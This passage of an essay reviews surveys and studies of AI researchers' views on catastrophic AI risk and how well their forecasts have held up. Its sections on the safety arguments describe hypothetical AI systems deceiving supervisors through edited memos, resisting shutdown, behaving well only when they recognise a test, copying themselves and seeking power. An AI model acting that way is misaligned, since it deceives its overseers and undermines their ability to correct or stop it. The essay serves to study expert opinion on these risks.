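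The correction reduces the gap for extremely bad outcomes from 37 points to 7. The remaining gap is unlikely to be chance in groups this large, but it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07. People who had thought more about the subject also gave a higher median probability to extremely good outcomes, so thinking about it seems to go with expecting more extreme results of both kinds, and only slightly with worry.

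Grace and colleagues don't claim that thinking about the subject caused the difference, since the concern may have come first. The comparison is also only indirect evidence about what researchers know, and it leaves out the only answer option that mentioned reading, "a moderate amount".

### Unfamiliarity or disagreement

Field's conclusion has some support. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the safety terms, and most of the sample knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. People can't weigh and reject an argument they have never encountered in some form, so at least some scepticism must have another source, perhaps films in which machines become conscious and turn on people. One of Field's respondents named that plot as the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI.

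But Field's own figures don't support the claim that unfamiliarity matters more than disagreement. Overall, 37% of respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 29% of those who already knew about instrumental convergence. Even if knowing the idea caused the whole difference, teaching it to everyone would leave nearly four-fifths of the agreement in place. On the same assumption, agreement that people can always turn AIs off would fall by more than half, from 35% to 15%. Without the seven safety researchers, it would fall by only about two-fifths.

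The 29% are informed sceptics, at least by their own account. Outside the survey, the best-known example is Yann LeCun, who has argued about the subject in public for years. Some of Field's respondents also gave specific disagreements. One wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can be highly capable without having goals of its own. Another thought the main danger was slow damage to society from fake news and growing inequality, rather than a rogue AI. More reading might not change either person's mind, because the first rejects a premise of the argument and the second thinks other dangers matter more.

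AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents for their opinion of an argument they had just read. It was Stuart Russell's claim that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. This idea is known as instrumental convergence, though the survey didn't use the term. Of the 1,322 people who answered, only 14% said that the argument pointed to no real problem or to an unimportant one. That gives Field some support, since few researchers dismissed the argument once they had read it. But 31% thought the problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. Since they had all just read the same summary, lack of exposure to the argument can't explain this disagreement.

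Research on public attitudes to science is another reason for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues write that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, and that social research has shown this explanation is flawed. A person can understand how a technology works and still distrust the company that sells it or care more about the harms. This research is about the public, and experts may differ, but they too have values and loyalties that affect how they judge a risk.

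Each side can attribute the other's view to ignorance. More than half of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 blamed people's concerns about AI largely on misunderstanding. In Field's survey, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than the others. This is weak evidence that worry about AI comes from not knowing enough machine learning, about as weak as the evidence for Field's conclusion. The same few safety researchers may be responsible for both patterns, since they rated themselves lower on the difficult machine-learning terms.

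A better survey would first test whether sceptics understand the argument, for example with the multiple-choice question about the hospital waiting list, and then ask those who understand it which step they reject. If most sceptics could explain why a system with a harmless goal might resist shutdown, but still thought that nobody will build such a system, they would be disagreeing with the argument, not misunderstanding it. If most chose the answer about a survival instinct, Field's explanation would look much stronger.

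## What happens when researchers are shown the arguments

Several teams have presented the safety arguments to people and recorded their responses, which helps show how much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The shortest exposure was a text that took less than five minutes to read, and the longest was a debate on which some participants spent about a hundred hours.

### The Gates interviews

Of the 97 researchers in Vael Gates's analysis, 92 had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021, and the other five were found through recommendations. Most were early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were PhD students.

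Gates built up to the safety arguments in steps, beginning with the researchers' own work, their hopes and worries about AI, and what the world might look like in fifty years. Gates then described how more money, talent and computing power might lead to systems able to do every current human job, and asked whether this would ever happen. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 researchers said it would.

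The alignment problem came next, with the example of the AI chief executive told to maximise profit and "try not to exploit people". The last argument was about instrumental convergence applied to shutdown and oversight, which Gates called instrumental incentives. The AI executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If it needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make them refuse.

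Gates's team counted a researcher as accepting an argument if they ever called it valid. Many also called the same argument invalid at another point, so the table gives both counts. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to the argument | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
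| Did both | at least 18 | at least 15 |
| Called it valid and never invalid | at most 37 (39%) | at most 40 (44%) |

The share who accepted the alignment argument is either a clear majority or well under half, depending on how one counts the people who gave both answers. The coding adds more uncertainty because one person who knew what the study was about did most of it, and Gates did not check all of it.

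About 64% of researchers who already knew of AI alignment called the alignment argument valid, compared with about 53% of those who didn't, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Specialty seemed to matter more. More than half of those in computer vision and in language processing never called the argument valid, compared with 18% of those who worked on safety, privacy, fairness and related subjects.

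### Objections and replies

Researchers who rejected the alignment argument often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work. Developers have fixed many other faults, they reasoned, and a company can't sell a product that ignores its instructions. Defenders of the argument reply that this process corrects only the faults people notice. If a system has learned to produce work that looks right to its supervisors, customers may be happy with it for years. Trial and error also requires that people can recover from the errors, which defenders of the argument doubt.

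Other researchers said that developers will test systems before releasing them. The usual reply is that a capable system might recognise a test. For example, a trading program might be willing to break the rules whenever this raised its profits. If it could tell a simulated market from a real one, its best plan would be to obey the rules in the simulation, because otherwise nobody would let it trade. This reply is strongest for very capable systems, because weaker ones would probably hide their behaviour badly, and developers who caught them could learn what to look for.

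Some researchers said that nobody would design such a dangerous objective. This was also one of the two most common objections to the argument about instrumental incentives. Defenders answer that the designers needn't intend the danger. The AI executive's instructions contain no command to resist shutdown that the designers could delete. The other common objection was that people, or other AI systems, will supervise the machine. One reply, illustrated by Gates's memo example, is that supervisors can be misled if they depend on the machine for their information.

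Several researchers pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Employees cheat and companies pollute, they said, yet society copes. Defenders of the safety arguments reply that society copes because no cheat is vastly more capable than everyone else or can make ten thousand copies of himself. The disagreement is then about how powerful AI will become, so someone who expects only modest improvements can consistently reject the reply.

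Another 17 people said misuse worried them more than misaligned AI. These researchers had just heard the arguments, so unfamiliarity can't explain all their objections. But they answered on the spot, and many might have given up an objection, or found a better one, after a week's thought.

### Five months later

Gates asked some of the researchers at the end of their interviews whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of the 58 who answered (41%) said yes. The share was probably lower across the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unpersuaded or frustrated.

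In July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates followed up by emailing 86 of the researchers. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

The email included no question about what the effect was. Among the 47 who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. Some of the unconvinced may have been persuaded later, while others may have become more confident in their objections or just remembered an interesting conversation. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would have reported a change of beliefs after five months of ordinary AI news.

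Thirteen researchers had told Gates they might be interested in working on alignment. Most wanted to learn more first, or to have a specific research question or an incentive. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none had done anything new. This could be chance, since even if each had the same 15% probability of acting as everyone else, there would be about a one in six chance that none of the eleven acted. Still, expressing interest at the end of an interview is weak evidence that someone will change what they work on.

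### Which texts researchers prefer

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns then chose authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Researchers rated *More Is Different for AI* highest. It is a series of essays by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt on how to think about future systems. Gates's own talk about the interviews came second, followed by essays by two more machine-learning researchers, Sam Bowman and John Schulman. Stuart Russell's 2014 piece on alignment was fifth and a talk by Paul Christiano sixth. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and a talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came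 last. Gates and Burns think highly of the three lowest-rated pieces, which are also popular among effective altruists.

In their comments, the researchers asked to hear from people in AI and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. A technical text by a colleague has advantages with these readers because it uses methods they trust and starts from systems they know, so they can check part of the argument against their own experience.

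The study can't separate these advantages, because the pieces differed in style, author and conclusion. The researchers could see who had written each piece, and an online commenter on the study suggested switching the names to test how much status mattered. Everyone also went through the material in the same order, so they reached Cotra's essay after Carlsmith had made a similar case.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Steinhardt's essays scored 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and another reader calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance 29% of the time. That calculation treats the scores as coming from different people, but the same people rated both pieces, so comparing each person's two ratings would be a more sensitive test.

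The ratings also don't measure persuasion. Steinhardt's essays barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, while the two lowest-rated pieces argue for such a risk directly. Researchers may have preferred the essays because they contained less to disagree with. If so, the study partly measured which conclusions researchers liked, and sending them the most popular text would barely change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. To test whether a piece changed those estimates, Gates and Burns would have needed to ask for them before and after researchers read it.

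### A five-minute reading

In Field's survey, respondents rated the nine statements about AI safety, read a short text and then rated the statements again. Survey software randomly assigned each person one of four texts. The first was an excerpt from the same piece by Russell. The second came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns about powerful technologies in general. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. The fourth, a control, was a WIRED article on preventing the malicious use of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

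On average, the 87 people who reached the last part of the survey became slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say technical researchers should be concerned about them, but neither change was statistically significant. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some complained about naive extrapolation from past trends, and one saw only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

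Field takes the similar responses to such different texts as support for the idea that experts hold robust, coherent worldviews. The experiment was too small to support this. With *n* people per text, the smallest difference between two texts that a study will detect 80% of the time, measured in standard deviations, is about

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

With 87 people divided among four texts, about 22 read each one. Groups of that size can reliably reveal a difference between two texts only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Ratings of whether catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19, so one text would have had to move its readers about one point further than another on the five-point scale.

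The first round of ratings can make the test more sensitive, because it shows where each person started. If the correlation between the two rounds is ρ, the detectable difference is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). People who answer the same question twice within a few minutes usually give similar answers, and a correlation of 0.87 would halve the detectable difference, to about half a point.

If Russell's excerpt had moved three in ten readers one step towards concern, and the control had moved nobody, the average shift would have been 0.3 points, which is a lot for five minutes' reading. Field's experiment would have had about a 13% chance of detecting that shift using only the second ratings, and about a 39% chance using both sets. To detect it reliably, Field would have needed about 250 people per text using only the second ratings, or about 60 using both.

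The experiment therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. The choice of control may also have hidden part of the effect. The control was an article about malicious uses of AI, which can also make readers more worried, and this would reduce the difference between the control and the other texts.

### Newcomers move more than experts

An hour-long event at Harvard University in March 2026 produced a clearer shift, though few in the audience were academic researchers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that 89 people answered the same questions before and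 after, and that the group's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Most people (61%) kept their estimate in the same range, and those who changed it were mainly the ones who knew least. Of the 15 who had heard or read "a little" about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard "a great deal", 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did so, and two lowered theirs. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as the others did.

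This fits the idea that an argument has most of its effect the first time a person hears it. But newcomers may also be more willing to agree with a confident speaker, and the study had no control group. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison, including 40 who answered beforehand but not afterwards. Some of them may have left because they found the talk unconvincing.

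### Four months of argument, then two more

Much longer exposure to the arguments has not changed people's views much. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The institute later found the two groups about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Participants had incentives both to forecast well and to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

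Critics thought the test was too weak. In July 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't seen the arguments about AI before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute had already run a smaller, more intensive study that April and May, partly to assess such criticisms. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

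The study had eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view.

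The table gives the median estimates from both studies. "Existential catastrophe" means extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Outcome by 2100 | More worried side | Less worried side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI (2022 tournament) | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI (2022 tournament) | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI (2023, at the start) | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
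| Existential catastrophe from AI (2023, at the end) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

Even the small convergence in 2023 had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them (one more corrected a typing error), and the group's mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

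Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the gap. In a survey at the end, the two groups gave much the same best arguments for each side. Concerned participants wrote, as an argument for scepticism, that killing every human would be very hard. One sceptic listed among the best arguments for concern that instrumental convergence is "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions". These sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, which most of Field's respondents barely knew, and their median estimate was still about one in 800.

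Rosenberg and colleagues chose people for their disagreement, so the ratio of 167 doesn't describe experts in general. All the sceptics had ended the four-month tournament with an estimate of extinction from AI below 1%, which excluded anyone the arguments had persuaded by then from the sceptical group. The study is good evidence that well-informed people can continue to disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, but it provides little evidence of how much a typical AI researcher would change their estimate on hearing the arguments for the first time.

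### The questions that divide the two sides

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. The researchers calculated the estimates for "no" from these answers. The table shows the group medians for five of the more informative questions.

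| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
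| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Technology able to cause extinction is on the way | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

The question about self-copying AI was one of the best at bringing the two sides together. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but the sceptics thought a "yes" very unlikely, so they didn't expect their views to change much. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

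This is partly because a consistent person's present estimate must equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she now gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, she can't believe there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A confident sceptic must therefore expect to remain one, even if some possible discovery would alarm her.

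Each side's estimates also depended on whether people it trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that such a change would signal important new evidence, though deferring to peers could produce the same answers. Several popular topics mattered little, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030.

The two sides were closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, such as halving the population or making life miserable for most people. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

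These dates reflected different views about evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and were more willing to follow a chain of reasoning to an unfamiliar conclusion. Explaining instrumental convergence more clearly won't settle that difference, but a demonstration might, because the sceptics said that seeing AI systems seek power or resist shutdown in practice would persuade them more than theory had.

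### What nine months of progress changed

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked its standing panel the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The question used a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute reports that the average expected level among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Although AI had improved considerably in between, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

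In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

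Participants in the 2023 collaboration had found that progress in many particular abilities, such as writing code, was a poor guide to the risk. The panel's fast scenario is much more extreme than any of those milestones, which may be why it makes a fivefold difference. But people are still predicting what they would believe. Someone who says she would put the risk at 10% if progress were very fast may decide, when it happens, that the progress wasn't quite what she had in mind.

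## How good researchers' forecasts have been

A survey of researchers' expectations is a guide to the future only if those expectations tend to come true. The outcomes of several forecasts that AI Impacts collected in 2016, 2022 and 2023 are now known.

### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents aren't forecasting experts. Progress in AI also depends on matters outside the respondents' expertise, such as funding and politics, and experts in other fields have often forecast badly. The survey answers also vary so widely that few can be close to the truth. The team still thinks the average could be informative, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, and suggests using it alongside other evidence, such as hardware trends and economic models. But averaging more answers doesn't remove an error that most researchers share.

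O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as people with "privileged access" to the future. They prefer surveys that ask scientists to reflect on their own field, such as the AAAI survey. But the AAAI result they quote about scaling up current approaches is itself a forecast, as is the statement in their own survey that AGI is inevitable. Neither has a date, so nobody can ever prove it wrong. The AI Impacts forecasts have dates, so people can check them to find out how much the respondents knew.

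### Five tasks with known outcomes

The 2023 survey asked when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. About 250 people gave estimates for each task. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50% as the group's forecast.

| Task | Even chance by | Done by |
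|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2027 (2022 survey), 2025 (2023 survey) | 2024 at the latest |
| Download and fine-tune an open language model without human help | 2028 or earlier | March 2026 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in a popular open-source project without human help | About 2030–33 | August 2025 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2030–33 | November 2025 |
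| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | November 2026 |

The ranges for the security and Putnam tasks come from their place in the respondents' ranking. Respondents expected AI to do both within ten years of the survey, but only after it could write a bestselling novel, which they expected around 2030 according to AI Impacts.

The Python forecasts are from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which dates the achievement to 2023 or 2024. For *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave AI agents a small language model, one chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a benchmark. The best agents succeeded, but usually achieved less than the models' developers had. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA announced the results of a contest between autonomous security systems. The systems found 18 genuine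 flaws in open-source software, in addition to flaws the organisers had planted, and supplied 11 patches for genuine flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was then found with AI in November 2026. The survey question required a solution "without more input from humans", so a proof that mathematicians helped steer would not strictly count. But even if a fully independent solution had taken until 2036, the forecast would still have been 14 years too late.

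Researchers also misjudged which tasks would be hard for AI. Grace and colleagues note that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem or prove publishable theorems. AI did the mathematics three years after the survey, so the gap would have been only three years even if AI could have written the novel on the day of the survey. Asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers, against 56 for healthcare practitioners). They may have overrated the difficulty of their own kind of work, or assumed that tasks people find hard must also be hard for machines.

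The table makes the forecasts look worse than the full list would. As of December 2026, a forecast for 2033 has proved too late if AI has already done the task, but it can't prove too early until 2033 has passed. Checking only the tasks that AI has completed therefore turns up mostly forecasts that were too late. Respondents gave an even chance that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house by 2040, and that forecast could still prove too early, since robots may need longer.

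### A better record from 2016

It is fairer to score the forecasts for every milestone, including those AI hasn't reached. Levermore (2023) did this in March 2023 for the first AI Impacts survey, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone happened, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

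The researchers scored 0.21. They had expected nine milestones by then, and Levermore judged that ten had happened. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29), so their forecasts had no obvious tendency to be too early or too late. The blogger Scott Alexander also graded the 2016 forecasts, in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and called them "just right".

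Ten of the survey's 32 milestones had happened, or about 31%. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance would have matched the researchers' score of about 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the researchers deserve credit for judging the overall pace. But they were apparently not much good at predicting which milestones would come first, a weakness that also appears in their later forecasts about mathematics.

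More recent forecasts weren't always better. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys and found that the 2022 and 2023 forecasts gave later dates than the 2016 forecasts for 15 of them. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write simple Python code by 2026, and the 2022 respondents expected it by 2027. Alexander dates the achievement to 2021, which would mean it had already happened when the 2022 respondents made their forecast.

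Part of this error comes from the survey's method. AI Impacts kept old tasks on the list even if AI had already done them. The curves it fitted to the answers start at the survey date, so the forecast for a task that was already feasible will always seem too late. Respondents may also have set a higher standard than Alexander for "concise, efficient, human-readable" code. These problems affect the Python task far more than the Millennium Prize forecast, which was decades out.

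### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers forecast an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047. Their forecast for full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation, moved from 2164 to 2116.

The two shifts are about the same size relative to the time remaining, although the second is much larger in years. The forecast for HLMI went from 38 years away to 24, a cut of 37%, and the forecast for full automation went from 142 years away to 93, a cut of 35%. Forecasts for nearer tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved later. The one-year average is roughly what a cut of about a third would produce over a short period. For example, a task that was six years away in 2022 would move from 2028 to about 2027.

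Grace and colleagues tested the answers of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities and found that a shift as large as the one for HLMI would arise by chance about once in 10,000 surveys. The extra conferences included in 2023 don't explain the shift, because researchers who had published at them gave nearly the same date for HLMI as the other respondents. Researchers had good reason to change their forecasts, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the surveys.

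But the earlier surveys make it harder to see the shift as a measured response to evidence. The forecast date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues newly contacted in 2019 also gave 2060, though mostly for a less demanding kind of machine. The forecast therefore moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3, and then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. Perhaps language models did not surprise researchers until late 2022. Many may also not have thought about the date until ChatGPT made the subject hard to avoid, and they may change their answer just as easily after the next surprise.

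The forecast for full automation has changed even more. The 2016 survey put it in the late 2130s, the 2022 survey moved it about 26 years later, and the 2023 survey moved it 48 years earlier. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so chance may account for some of the movement. Answers to another set of questions give the HLMI date more support. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then calculated how long the rest would take at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation.

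Researchers also disagree widely, which the average does not show. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that machines could do all of them by 2048, but a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. Few researchers seem to have realised this. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% answered "a lot".

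The forecast date moved thirteen years in fourteen months, so it is best read as a record of what researchers thought at the time. The 2047 forecast was two years old when the final paper came out in October 2025, and most of the outcomes in the table of five tasks came at about that time or later.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a direct comparison between subject experts and skilled forecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. The first three rows are benchmarks for language models.

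| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

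The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect rapid technological progress, which makes forecasts more accurate only when progress is in fact rapid.

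In the dispute about privileged access, these results count as evidence that expertise seems to help, since educated members of the public did far worse than both groups, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Expertise helped no more than practice at forecasting, though, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports Grace and colleagues' decision to look at averages. Their respondents may still have been less accurate than the tournament's experts, because the AI Impacts questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, while the experts had months to think and compare arguments.

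The superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI more than the experts have. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. If AI keeps advancing faster than expected, the superforecasters will be more accurate than the experts this time.

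### From capabilities to catastrophe

Researchers who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. The overall chance of catastrophe from HLMI is the chance that it arrives times the chance of catastrophe if it does, and the record on tasks and benchmarks tests only the first factor. Suppose a researcher gave a 70% chance to HLMI this century and a 5% chance to catastrophe if it arrived, which makes 3.5% overall. If she became certain that HLMI was coming, her overall estimate would rise only to 5%. It would go higher only if she also came to think HLMI was more dangerous, and an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence of that.

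Speed can also affect the second factor. If her 5% assumed that safety researchers would have until 2047, she should raise it when she comes to expect HLMI in 2030. If she thinks the danger comes mainly from how people choose to use AI, or that the problem will be easy whenever it arises, the earlier date may change nothing. In the AI Impacts survey where respondents forecast HLMI thirteen years earlier than before, the mean probability they gave to extinction from any AI cause hardly changed.

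The tournament data also give no reason to trust either side more on the long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of each long-term risk. Levermore writes in AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* that accuracy on near-term questions may not predict accuracy on more distant ones.

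Researchers can't build a track record on forecasts of human extinction from AI. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, survival will be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1%, so their chances of survival are 95% and 99.9%. If humanity reaches 2100, an observer who began by trusting them equally should favour the second person by only about 51 to 49.

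Forecasts about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe are easier to check. The 2023 AI Impacts forecast about whether users will know the true reasons for a system's choices can be checked in 2028. Respondents also judged how likely some leading systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043, and the median answer was below an even chance only for "take actions to attain power". One tournament question, which closes in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.
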